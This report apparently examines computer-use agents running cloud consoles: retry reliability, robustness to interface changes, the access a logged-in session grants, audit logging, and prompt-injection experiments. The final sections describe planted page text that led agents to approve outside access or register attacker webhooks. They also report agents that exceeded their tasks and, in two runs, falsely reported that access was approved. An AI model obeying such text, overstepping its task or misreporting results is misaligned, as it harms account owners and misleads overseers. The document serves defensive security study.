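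The true figure is probably somewhere between these extremes. For Claude, GPT-5 and Kimi in the OSWorld experiment, the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs was 70% to 87% of the single-run score. For the three smaller models, which completed far fewer tasks, it was 55% to 67%. Alibaba Cloud's model had a single-run score closer to those of the stronger group. That group's ratios would put its true figure at about 45% to 55%, although the software and tasks were different.

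The model could do many of the tasks reliably and some not at all, so a company could use repeated trials to learn which jobs to give it. The results were much less random than they would have been if every task had the same 63.52% chance of success on each independent run. In that case, only 26% of tasks would have succeeded all three times, and 95% at least once.

The same calculation for Gemini, with a pass@1 of 65.34% and a pass@3 of 79.86%, gives a range of 36% to 58%. Gemini was ahead on both published measures but may have been less consistent. For a job that an agent performs every week, consistency could matter more than a two-point lead in the average.

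### When a second attempt is safe

Retries are well suited to checking documentation, because the accounts are disposable and another attempt costs about a dollar or less with most of the models tested. A false failure could send a product team looking for a mistake in a correct help page. In Alibaba Cloud's figures, the trained model succeeds in 63.52% of single runs and completes 75.18% of tasks within three attempts, so two retries would turn about 32% of its failed first runs into successes (11.66 of 36.48 percentage points). If the retries fail too, the page is more likely to be wrong.

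In a production account, a second attempt starts with whatever changes the first one made, whereas every repeated run in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' main comparison starts from the task's initial state. If an agent creates a server but fails to attach it to the load balancer, the next run starts with an extra server. If the agent then follows the instructions from the beginning, it creates another one, and the company pays for both. The agent may then attach the wrong server, because the two have similar names.

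Some half-finished changes do more damage. If an agent switching an Azure server to spot pricing stops after deleting the old server, the service stays offline, and a retry that starts by looking for the old server won't find it. An agent that opens a firewall port for a test and then runs out of turns may leave the port open, and a later run can succeed without closing it.

Retries also depend on noticing the failure. In the OSWorld trials, the scoring program sent the agent a failure signal. On a console, an agent that wrongly reports success gets no second attempt, and its unfinished changes stay in place until someone notices them.

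After a failed run in production, it is safer to find out what the run changed before doing anything else. The audit log can help, but its entries arrive with a delay, so an agent that retries immediately may not see its own last change there. The agent also needs to inspect the resources themselves and decide whether to finish the job or undo the changes. Neither Alibaba Cloud's test nor the OSWorld trials measured how well agents do this.

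## What happens when the interface changes

A console page can change when the provider redesigns it, when a pop-up briefly covers part of it, or when a list refreshes while the agent is deciding where to click. There appears to be no published test of the same agent on the same console tasks before and after a real redesign. In tests on other software, pop-ups, delays and similar disturbances made agents fail between 14% and 79% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. When a target moved while an agent was deciding, clicks on the target's old position could miss every time.

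### How each change affects each kind of agent

The effects of an interface change depend partly on whether the agent works from screenshots, DOM text or numbered labels. The likely effects in the table are inferences from how each method finds an element.

| Change | Screenshots and coordinates | DOM text | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The agent sees the new page but may not recognise a new icon or layout. | New references work, but saved scripts that rely on old element names fail. | A new type of control may get no label. |
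| Pop-up or similar disturbance | The pop-up hides the target, or a new screen resolution shifts it. | The hidden button may still be in the text, so the agent tries to click something it can't reach. | The pop-up adds labels of its own and may cover others. |
| Page changes before the click | The click lands on whatever is now at that position. | The click follows the element, or returns an error if the page has replaced it. | The result depends on whether the software remembers the element or only its position. |

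The agent's existing knowledge of the page also matters. An agent that reads every page afresh can find a button that has moved to another menu, but help pages, saved procedures and habits from training are still based on the old page, whichever format the agent uses.

### How often the instructions are wrong

Rong and colleagues say documentation drifts because product teams change the console on a fast release cycle, while people write and maintain the help pages by hand, and nothing automatically keeps the two consistent. Alibaba Cloud checked 54,000 procedures, and its product teams confirmed 4,399 defects, about 8 for every 100 procedures. That was 91% of the defects the system reported, so it must have reported about 4,830.

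The defect count is good evidence that written instructions are often unreliable, but it doesn't measure how often a redesign breaks an agent. The 8% figure isn't the share of procedures that would defeat an agent, because one procedure can contain several defects and an agent may easily cope with a renamed button. But the system also failed to complete 24% of the procedures and may have missed defects in those. The team doesn't separate defects caused by a change to the console from pages that were wrong from the start.

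### The missing "Batch Modify" button

One of the team's test tasks came from a help page about changing the parameters of several databases at once. The instructions used a "Batch Modify" button that the current console didn't have. The model trained only by imitation went into a loop and never recovered. After reinforcement learning, the model detected the mismatch and changed the parameters on each database individually. It succeeded in two of three runs.

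The team chose this single example to illustrate what the further training had achieved, but loops of this kind are common. *StressWeb* (2026) is a benchmark that runs web agents on normal and altered sites. Agents took the same action twice in a row in 58.4% of runs on unaltered sites, and in up to 96.6% of runs on sites with what the researchers call semantic perturbations. Some repeats are harmless, such as scrolling down twice, but one run on the altered sites repeated an action 92 times.

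Whether an agent should work around a missing button depends on the job. If the aim is to check a help page, the agent should report that the button is missing. A check of the audit log would pass a run that changed the right parameters by another route, so the defect could go unnoticed unless the agent recorded it separately. For an engineer who just wants the parameters changed, the workaround is useful, but if the agent stops halfway, some databases will have the new settings and others the old ones.

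### Tests on redesigned websites

A redesign can move or rename buttons, and it can also reorganise the steps of a task such as changing the currency in an app. *MAGNET* (2026), a paper on phone agents, calls this reorganisation "workflow drift". An agent may recognise every control on the new page and still follow the old order of steps.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested how agents cope with interface changes, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions based on web design from different eras. The data and the 231 tasks stayed the same across versions, while the layout, the underlying code and some of the steps changed. Agents that used images were vulnerable to these changes. Text-based agents coped better before training, but training on a single version made them brittle when the interface changed.

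That result should concern anyone who trains a model on one console, as Alibaba Cloud did. A possible remedy is to write a plan that doesn't mention page details, have a stronger agent carry it out on every version, and train on the successful runs. With this method, Ishmam and Marino raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, from 20.4% to 37.7%. Their results may overstate the problem for a current frontier model, because they tested small open models and because eras of web design differ much more than most console releases do.

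The closest test of a real redesign used GitLab. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) had agents learn workflows on version 15.7 and reuse them on versions 16.11 and 18.9. Their system stores each workflow as a notebook. Every step has written guidance and may also have code, with checks that run before and after the code. If the page has changed and a check fails, the agent follows the written guidance for that step and can still use the code in later steps.

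The system scored 1.7 points lower on GitLab 16.11 with workflows from the old version than with newly learned ones, and 0.6 points higher on 18.9. The other methods that reused past experience lost 10.6 to 14.4 points. Old and new workflows were compared on the same release, so the differences show the effect of outdated memory, not whether the new release was harder to use than the old one. Still, the result supports keeping a plain statement of each step's purpose alongside any script that clicks through a console.

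### A before-and-after test for a console

*A Decade in a Day* (2026) ran the same tasks on four releases of six applications, keeping the agent software, starting files, permissions, time limit and success checks the same. This design would suit a study of cloud consoles, although the agents in the paper used each application's programmatic interface instead of clicking.

Researchers can install an old desktop program, but they can't install an old version of AWS's console. They would need the provider's help, or a transition period in which customers can switch between the old and new pages. The test could then work as follows:

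1. Fix the version of the AI model and the software around it, and prepare identical accounts with the resources each task needs.
2. Run each task several times on both versions of the console, in random order, so that an outage or a slow day doesn't affect only one version.
3. Repeat the runs with screenshots, DOM text and numbered labels.
4. Give the agent the old instructions in some runs, updated instructions in others, and only the goal in the rest.
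5. Check the final state of the account, including whether the agent changed anything else.

Varying the instructions would separate two possible causes of a lower score. If the agent did worse only with the old instructions, the provider could fix the problem by updating its help pages. If it also did worse when given only the goal, the new page would be harder for the agent to use.

A simple comparison would need about 380 independent runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to 53% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks on both versions should reduce that number.

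### Pop-ups and other disturbances

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine disturbances, one at a time, to the 369 tasks of the original OSWorld. The agents worked from screenshots. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by three of the nine models. UI-TARS is a family of models that specialise in operating screens.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | UI-TARS (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
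|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | 10.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Login request | 10.5 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Minimised window | 20.8 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| No network | 22.0 | 19.8 | 7.0 |
| Accidental click | 22.5 | 14.4 | 4.6 |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3 | 20.4 | 6.6 |

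Pop-ups, login requests and changes of resolution each reduced UI-TARS-1.5's successes by more than half. Subtitles and marks made little difference, and with this many tasks, gaps of one or two percentage points could be due to chance. The model averaged 18.1% over the nine disturbances. The paper's average of 18.7% also includes the undisturbed run.

The agents sometimes clicked on a pop-up even though the button they needed was fully visible. After an accidental click opened a menu, they tended to explore it or assume they had opened it themselves. They also kept working without a network connection, or at a login prompt for which they had no password. Failing at such a prompt isn't entirely the agent's fault, because the right response is to stop and ask for help. An agent returning to a console after its session has expired would face much the same situation.

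Sun and colleagues reduced some of these losses by training UI-TARS-1.5 on disturbed tasks and adding a second model, which checks the starting conditions and describes what has changed on the screen. The success rate rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups, from 10.5% to 20.2% with login requests, and by less than one percentage point with a changed resolution. The improvement is probably overstated, because the training tasks came from the benchmark itself and the second model could request a reset when the environment was faulty.

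The models tested in *AgentHijack* are old, and most did badly even without disturbances. GPT-4o completed 5.4% of the undisturbed tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.2%, so their scores could hardly fall much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since completed about 70% of OSWorld tasks in a single run. The *AgentHijack* results are therefore more useful for identifying which disturbances cause trouble than for estimating how much a current agent's score would drop.

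*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with newer models on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, using 42 types of disturbance. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six used GPT-5.5. The scores are pass@3, with at most ten steps per attempt.

Every agent completed fewer tasks with disturbances. The best web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. OpenManus had the smallest relative loss, at 13.8%. The two phone agents both started at 40.0%, but one fell to 25.7% and the other, AppAgent, fell to 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so AppAgent went from completing 14 to completing three.

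| Kind of disturbance | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|
| Delays, interruptions and timing mismatches | 35.3% |
| Misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Controls that respond in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Changes in appearance or visibility | 16.0% |

Timing problems did the most damage. This is a concern for consoles because slow dropdowns also caused failures in Alibaba Cloud's tests. Wu and colleagues counted only the best of three attempts, so the losses could have been larger with a single attempt. However, the ten-step limit may have increased the losses, because closing a pop-up uses a step. The results for individual types of disturbance are less reliable than those for the four groups, because each type was tested on only about four web tasks.

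Disturbances also changed how the agents worked when they succeeded. The researchers counted the steps that an agent added, dropped or replaced, and divided the total by the number of steps in its undisturbed run. The average was 0.81 even when both runs succeeded, or about eight changes for a ten-step task. On a console, an added or replaced step might only open another page, but it could also change a setting.

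Unsafe actions also became more common, and the share of Claude Computer Use's runs without one fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Some of the disturbances were deceptive, such as a fake search bar, which a provider is unlikely to put in its own console, so the fall is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary pop-up would lead to a dangerous click.

When only the appearance of the page changed, agents that clicked by coordinates lost relatively few tasks, while several that selected elements lost more. This seems to contradict *TimeWarp*, in which image-based agents were more vulnerable. However, the two studies tested different models and changes, and Wu and colleagues call their comparison of agent designs exploratory because the seven agents also differed in many other ways. Neither study gives a good reason to choose one format over another for a console.

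### When the page changes before the click

An agent can choose the right button and still miss it because the page has moved on. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, explain such failures by tracking when the page changes, when the agent can see the change, when it commits to an action, and when the application receives that action. They distinguish four failures:

- The agent misses an event because it ends before the next observation. A brief error message on a console could disappear in this way.
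- The agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available.
- The action is correct when the agent commits to it, but the page changes before the action arrives.
- The action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

In one experiment, the agent had to click a Continue button. Two seconds after the page appeared, while the model was still working, a banner opened above the button and pushed it down. In another, the agent had to type a four-digit code, which the page replaced after two seconds. A third used a moving balloon as the target. The researchers compared sending the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and updating only the click position or code just before acting. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded with Qwen3.8-27B.

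| Change | Original action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner moves the button | 0 | not reported | 100 |
| Page replaces the code | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the page changed once and then stayed still. It failed when the balloon kept moving, because the balloon's new position was out of date by the time the second run finished. At 2 pixels per second, rerunning the model caused a miss even though the original click would have hit the balloon. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second.

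The zeros show what happens when a change occurs while the agent is making a decision, but not how often this happens, because Chen and Wang deliberately timed the changes to fall within the model's response. Their updating method also relied on code written for each task that specified what to look for, which a general agent would have to work out for itself. And updating a position can't help when the right action has changed, as when a signal to buy becomes a signal to sell.

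### A server list that reorders itself

The same thing could happen in a console's list of servers, although this is an inference and nobody has measured it. Suppose the list shows the newest servers first, each row is 40 pixels high, and the agent chooses to click a server's Stop button at y = 420. Before the click arrives, a colleague creates a server and the list refreshes. Every row moves down 40 pixels, so the click, though aimed correctly, lands on Stop for the server that used to be one row higher. In Chen and Wang's experiment the misplaced click hit a harmless banner, but here it would hit a working button for the wrong server.

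The risk depends on the agent's speed. If a list refreshes every 30 seconds and 5.3 seconds pass between the screenshot and the click, as in one of Chen and Wang's tests, a refresh falls in that gap about 18% of the time. With a model that takes 35 seconds, at least one refresh is certain. Most refreshes would do no harm because the rows would stay in the same order.

An agent using DOM text would often avoid the mistake, because its references expire when the refresh replaces the rows. But some pages keep the same row elements and replace only the text inside them, so an old reference could still work and act on a different server. Numbered labels have the same weakness if the software connects each number to a row element without checking which server the row contains.

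A safer approach is for the agent to open the server's own page and check the identifier before stopping the server. The software that carries out the click could also compare the identifier in the row with the one the agent chose, and cancel the click if they differ. A confirmation dialog helps only if it names the server and the agent reads the name.

### Interface designs that help agents

Providers can also make their pages easier for agents to use. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UI-Verse, a set of interfaces that offer the same word-processing functions in different designs. The original designs already followed standard usability advice for people. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after each change. Agent S3 combines GPT-5.4-Mini for planning with a smaller model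 for clicking.

| Change to the design | Qwen3-VL (8B) | OpenCUA (7B) | Agent S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the current state clearly visible | 13 → 31 | 12 → 32 | 26 → 49 |
| Keep layouts and controls consistent | 26 → 38 | 13 → 23 | 18 → 45 |
| Add clear controls for moving forward, going back and recovering | 10 → 30 | 15 → 35 | 20 → 40 |
| Provide simple help and ready-made procedures | 3 → 38 | 8 → 23 | 18 → 41 |
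| All four | 13 → 59 | 12 → 54 | 21 → 61 |

One original design required the agent to drag an image to rotate it, and the revision added explicit rotation controls. With all four changes, Qwen3-VL and Agent S3 also took about half as long per task, and OpenCUA took about a third less time.

These gains would be smaller across a whole application, because Liu and colleagues wrote tasks that depended on the parts they had changed. Two of the three agents used small models, which probably benefited more from a clearer page than a frontier model would. People who compared screenshots and sample workflows mostly rated the old and new designs as equally good, but having them do the tasks would have given stronger evidence.

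A cloud provider could replace ten identical Edit icons in its console with buttons that include the server's name, keep error messages visible until the user closes them, and hold list rows in place until the user asks for a refresh. An agent trained on the old console might still do worse at first, even if the new one were clearer. UI-Verse compared separate designs and did not test agents that had learned one design and then had to use another.

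## What access a logged-in browser session gives the agent

An agent that works in an engineer's logged-in browser can do almost anything the engineer could do there. Giving it a narrow task doesn't limit its access, because the cloud provider checks only the engineer's permissions. An agent asked to read a bill in an administrator's session could also delete a database or create a key that works for years. The evidence comes mostly from product documentation and analysis of how browsers work, so it is good evidence of what an agent could do but not of how often agents do it.

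### From sign-in to accepted request

Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens several services. On AWS, whose permission system is called IAM (identity and access management), a sign-in of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The engineer enters a password and usually a second factor, such as a code from a phone.
2. The sign-in portal starts a session, and the browser stores a cookie for it.
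3. The engineer picks an account. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, the service then takes on a role in that account for the engineer, which starts a second session with the role's permissions.
4. The console opens under that role and stores its own cookies in the browser.
5. At each click, the browser sends the cookies along, and the console makes an API request under the role. AWS checks whether the role allows that action on that resource.

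Signing in is the only step that verifies who is at the keyboard. An agent that takes over afterward passes every later check that the user would pass, because those checks depend only on the user's role.

When an engineer tells an agent to "read last month's spending", that instruction goes to the AI model, not to AWS. The request that reaches AWS contains an identity, an action and a target, but no purpose, so AWS can't distinguish a deletion the agent chose by mistake from one the engineer wanted. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, argues that services have treated a valid session as proof that the account holder chose the details of a request, and that this no longer holds once an agent is using the session. Telling the model to stick to its task may affect which actions it takes, but AWS would still accept any other action the session permits.

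### Reading a bill as an administrator

Suppose the engineer's role has AWS's standard administrator policy, which allows every action on every resource. The task requires only permission to read cost data. The table lists what else the same session permits, unless a company-wide rule blocks it.

| Action | Request on AWS | Needed for the task | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last month's costs | GetCostAndUsage | Yes | Nothing |
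| Delete a database | DeleteDBInstance | No | The data is gone, except for any backups |
| Open a network port | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress | No | The port stays open |
| Create a long-lived key | CreateAccessKey | No | The key works until someone disables it |
| Use the built-in command shell | Depends on the command | No | Whatever the commands changed |

Some of these actions have safeguards. For example, AWS blocks the deletion of a database that has deletion protection turned on, but an agent using an administrator's session can turn the protection off first.

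CloudShell, the console's built-in shell, is the most powerful item on the list. It opens from an icon in the navigation bar, and AWS says the credentials from the console sign-in are automatically available in it. AWS's example uses the shell to create a user group and add someone to the group. Users also have administrator rights inside the shell and can reach the internet from it, so Tenable's *2.20 Ensure access to AWSCloudShellFullAccess is restricted* warns that privileged users could send data out through it.

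The shell also makes an agent's clicking accuracy a poor guide to how much damage it could do. Even an agent that fails at long sequences of clicks, like the one in the Azure comparison, could do damage by clicking one icon and typing one command.

AWS has a separate permission for forwarding console credentials into CloudShell, so a company can give someone the console without a working shell. An administrator's role normally includes that permission. detection.fyi's *AWS Sensitive IAM Operations Performed via CloudShell* describes a rule that raises an alert when someone uses the shell to create credentials, manage users or attach permissions. The rule suggests that defenders take misuse of the shell seriously, but it doesn't show how often such misuse happens.

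### When the access ends

Access that depends on the session ends when the session expires, which can be long after the engineer signs out. According to AWS's *User interactive sessions*, the portal session lasts eight hours by default, and a company can extend it to 90 days. AWS sets the separate role session to one hour by default and allows up to 12.

Once a role session has started, it no longer depends on the portal. If an engineer with a 12-hour role session signs in at 9:00 and signs out of the portal at 9:10, the role session remains valid until 21:00. AWS says existing role sessions also run to their limit if the company disables or deletes the engineer's account. The engineer can't open anything new, and sessions in connected applications end within about 30 minutes. An administrator therefore can't count on signing the person out to stop an agent quickly, but can revoke the role's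 open sessions in AWS.

Standing access, such as a long-lived key, outlasts the session in which someone granted it. If an agent creates a key and an attacker gets it, the attacker can use the account the next day from another computer, without a browser or cookie. Creating a new user account, or a role that an outside account can take on, has a similar effect.

An agent can grant standing access with a single click. Hossen studied two such actions: pressing "Approve access" for a third-party application, and registering a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends an account's data from then on. Both look like minor set-up steps, and both remain in effect after the agent has finished.

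An open port and a deleted database also outlast the session, but neither gives anyone permissions in the cloud account, though the port does let strangers try to connect to a server. Ending the session reverses none of these changes, so someone has to find each one and undo it where possible.

### Other accounts within reach

Single sign-on gives the agent access to more than the console on the screen. After one login, AWS lets the user open every assigned account and application without signing in again. Suppose an engineer has a read-only role in a test account and an administrator's role in production. An agent that starts in the test account could return to the sign-on portal and open production as an administrator. The read-only role would not prevent this, because it limits only what the agent can do in the test account.

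Role switching has a similar effect within the console. A user whose current role has permission to take on another one can switch from a menu, sometimes into a different account. To find out what an agent can reach, a company therefore has to check the permissions of the starting role and then follow these links from role to role.

Signing out of one service may leave the others open. AWS's single sign-on doesn't support the protocol that signs a user out of all connected applications at once. The sessions for a company's main login page, the AWS portal and an application opened through the portal can end at different times.

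The engineer's browser is probably also logged in to email, team chat and the company's code repository. Email access matters because many services send password-reset links there. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists password resets among the ways an agent with open sessions could help an attacker take over an account. Repository access could matter just as much, since a change to infrastructure code can change the cloud account without anyone opening the console.

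### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could choose the name of the compiler's output file, so a user with no right to change the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by entering its name. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority on a target that someone else had chosen.

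Hossen applies this to browser agents, which act with the authority of the engineer's session but may take their target from a page they read. In one scenario, a support engineer asks an agent to summarise a page about exporting billing data. According to a note on the page, the work is blocked until someone clears an access review. The agent follows a link to another site, approves a third party's access to the account, and reports that it has removed the obstacle. This happened in every run of the main test when no defence was in place.

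*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a narrower definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses R for the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R,

that is, when the agent may access something that the user who gave the task may not. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary.

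This definition suits an agent with its own powerful account, but not one that uses a person's logged-in session. In an administrator's browser, the agent and the user have the same permissions, so the two conditions can never both hold. The page's author is the one without permission, so replacing s_user with s_author makes the condition fit Hossen's scenario. A check that tests only whether the user may perform the action would approve everything an administrator's agent did.

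Even instructions written in good faith can lead an agent to do damage. If an outdated help page names the wrong server, an agent could follow it and stop that server with the engineer's full permissions.

### Why browser protections don't stop the agent

Browsers and websites have several defences against one site misusing a login at another. These were designed to stop hostile code and disguised clicks, but an agent causes harm by using real pages in the normal way. The table combines analyses by Hossen and by Shapira and colleagues.

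| Protection | What it normally stops | Why the agent gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | A script on one site reads data from another site. | The agent reads one site, remembers the content and acts on another. |
| Checks for forged requests | Another site sends a request that carries the user's cookies. | The agent opens the real form and submits it. |
| Framing restrictions | A site hides the real page inside its own to capture a click. | The agent opens the real page directly. |
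| Content security policy | A page runs scripts from sources the site hasn't approved. | The instruction is plain text, so no script has to run. |
| Filters on user comments | A comment contains code. | An ordinary sentence passes the filter. |

A site's check for forged requests doesn't stop an outside page from acting through an agent. The site puts a secret value in its own form and rejects any request without it. A hostile site can't read the value, so its forged request fails. But an agent loads the genuine form, so the browser sends the secret value when the agent presses the button. The check verifies that the request came from the site's form, but it can't detect that an outside page chose what the agent entered.

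The same-origin policy stops scripts on one origin from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port, so the http and https versions of one address count as different origins. The policy doesn't stop people from copying and pasting between sites, and an agent can do the same automatically. During a console job, the agent could follow an instruction in a public bug report and change the cloud account, or it could paste account details into a public reply.

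Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that an agent can copy private data from one site to another without an attacker. They embedded one site's page inside another and asked an agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. With all three models tested, the agent copied private data from the embedded page in every run. It is debatable whether this was unauthorised, because the user had asked for a summary of everything visible. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted instructions, even though the agent remembered the first page. With planted instructions, all five agent browsers tested leaked data at least some of the time.

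Even if the same-origin policy were extended to agents, it would not fully protect cloud consoles. Outsiders can sometimes influence text that the console displays, such as a line in an application's log. An agent that followed an instruction there would stay within the console's own site, so the policy would not stop it.

### What an agent can do alone

Permission settings can be a misleading guide to what an agent can do. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, start from outcomes, such as deleting a particular file, and find the smallest group of participants that could bring each one about. A participant can be an agent, a person or an AI reviewer. They then calculate two main figures:

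- **System authority** is the share of listed outcomes that the system can reach at all.
- **Authority separation** is the average size of the smallest group, counting only reachable outcomes.

The researchers tested coding agents, not cloud consoles, but their method can be applied to the five actions in the billing example. In an administrator's session, the agent can perform all five alone, so system authority is 5/5 = 1 and separation is also 1. If the engineer had to approve every action except reading costs, all five would still be possible, but separation would rise to (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.8. If the session's role could only read costs, system authority would fall to 1/5.

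A control changes the result only if it covers every route to the outcome. If the approval applied only to the console's buttons for deleting databases, opening ports and creating keys, the agent could open CloudShell and do all three by command, so separation would fall back to 1.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real products. They checked 599 outcomes on three coding agents. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the shell available, and it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, which cut the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. Removing CloudShell from a console would probably have a smaller effect, because the agent could still use the console's buttons.

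In their results, OpenAI's Codex could reach 597 outcomes when it had to ask for approval and 599 in its "Full Access" mode, but the share it could reach alone rose from 53% to 100%. Handing an administrator's console session to an agent is a similar change, because the permissions stay the same but an engineer no longer judges how the agent uses them.

The method measures which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. It gives every outcome the same weight, so deleting a production database would count the same as reading a harmless file. It also counts a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant. Chen and colleagues point out that people accept most permission prompts, so a separation score of 2 may overstate the protection.

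### Four ways to give the agent a browser

What the agent inherits depends largely on which browser it uses. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents in the user's own browser, agents that start a clean browser on the user's computer, and agents in a remote browser, some of which keep logins between sessions. For console work, the main choices are these:

| Arrangement | Logins the agent starts with | Access to files on the engineer's computer |
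|---|---|---|
| Extension in the engineer's own browser | Every site where the engineer has an open session | If the engineer allows it |
| Separate profile on the same computer | None, until someone signs in there | Often, through the agent's software |
| Hosted browser with stored credentials | The accounts that the company has set up for it | None |
| Logged-out hosted browser | None | None |

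An extension inherits the most access. It can't read the browser's password store directly, but it can use autofill. In one demonstration by Shapira and colleagues, an extension called Do Browser opened a Facebook login form, made the autofilled password visible and sent it to an outside server. In another, it joined a video call with the camera and microphone on. Shapira and colleagues note that this attack works only if the user has already allowed the site to use them. The agent's access therefore depends on the permissions the browser has collected over the years as well as its open sessions.

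**A separate browser profile** keeps the engineer's existing logins away from the agent. If the engineer signs in only to the console there, the agent can't reach their email. But a profile that starts empty can collect logins over time, because Playwright's tool saves them by default. The agent may also be able to read local files. Shapira and colleagues got Browser Use, which starts a clean browser, to open a system file on the computer and send out its contents. Many engineers keep cloud keys in a local file, so an agent with no logins might still find a way into the cloud account.

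**A hosted browser** separates the agent from the engineer's computer. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a company can store login details that the agent uses to sign in without anyone present. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale* says the AI model never sees these credentials. That keeps the model from leaking them, but the logged-in session has the same permissions whether or not the model sees the password, and the model can still press the wrong button. Several agents can also share one set of credentials, which makes it harder to tell later which agent made a change.

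A logged-out browser can read public documentation but can't operate a console. *Mind the Web* gives a rough idea of how much risk staying logged out removes. Five of the nine kinds of attack it describes depend on something the agent has inherited, such as a session, a camera permission or access to files. The other four work on any agent. They stop the task, trap the agent in a loop, send it to another site or make it return false information. The false information could still affect the cloud account if an engineer acted on it.

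*Mind the Web* ran its demonstrations with 2025 agents on a website the researchers had built, so its high success rates are weak evidence about current products. Its account of the access an agent inherits in each setup is less dated, because that access depends more on the browser than on the model.

### What the audit log shows

When an agent uses an engineer's session, AWS's audit log records the engineer's identity. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists fields for the identity, the action, the time, the network address and the software that sent the request. None of these fields records whether a person or an AI agent chose the action.

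Several fields look helpful but answer a different question:

- The sign-in record can show that someone used a second factor. This is evidence that the engineer was there at sign-in, not that the engineer made a change three hours later.
- The network address could reveal a hosted browser, because its requests would normally come from another network. An extension shares the engineer's computer and therefore its address.
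- The software field can separate the console from the command line. In a sample record from AWS, a command typed in CloudShell appears with the shell's name and a mark showing that its credentials came from a console session. The record would look the same whether the engineer or the agent typed the command.

AWS does label some other kinds of delegated work. AI agents can call its services through AWS-run servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools), and AWS says these servers automatically mark every request they pass on. Permission rules can then treat the agent's requests differently from a person's. For outside vendors with temporary access, AWS's *CloudTrail* describes a log field that contains the vendor's account number. A browser agent's clicks don't go through either route, so the resulting requests have neither the automatic mark nor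 the vendor's account number.

The agent's own software has to supply the missing information. Microsoft's tool can store screenshots and a list of actions with their coordinates and times. An investigator could match a deletion in the cloud log to a click recorded a second earlier. This works well if the agent was alone in the session. If the engineer was using the same console at the time, a missing click is evidence that the engineer made the change only if the agent's record is complete.

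An agent's written summary is a poor substitute for either log. In Hossen's tests with a defence in place, the service rejected the agent's approval request in all 53 runs of the access-review scenario, but in two of those runs the agent told the user that the access had been approved.

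## Experiments with instructions planted in web pages

An outsider can plant text on a page that an agent reads to try to make the agent misuse the engineer's permissions. In an October 2026 paper, Hossen found that agents followed the planted text in all 73 runs without a defence. They either approved a stranger's access to an account or registered an outside address to receive its billing events. Anthropic had reported in July that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The results can both be correct because the tests used different models, safeguards and attacks. Neither Hossen nor Anthropic describes a prompt-injection test on a cloud console.

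### What the attacker controls

Hossen assumes an attacker who controls the text on one page that the agent reads during its task, such as a support ticket, a shared document, a review or a guide on another company's site. The attacker can also link to the service's public pages, register an application that requests access to accounts, and run a server that receives data. The attacker knows which model, software and defence are in use.

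The attacker can't change the user's task, the agent's prompt, the model or the browser, and has no login for the account. Many people are in this position, since anyone who can open a support ticket can write text that an agent may read.

Hossen judges each action by its details. An approval has three: the application that gets access, the account it gets access to, and the scope, meaning the permissions it receives. A webhook registration has one, the address that will receive the data. The details that a task authorises form its envelope, E, and an attack succeeds if the service completes a request *r* with

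r ∉ E.

When the user asks only for a summary, E is empty, so any approval counts as a success for the attacker.

### The two scenarios

In the consent scenario, the access-review case described earlier, the user asks only for a summary, but the agent approves a third party's access to the account. In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending set-up tasks listed in a guide. According to the planted text, billing events have no registered address yet, and the text gives one on an outside server.

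In each case, the planted text was two sentences long and visible on the page. It read like a routine note between colleagues and presented the action as a normal part of the work. It didn't tell the agent to ignore its user, which would have been the most obvious warning sign.

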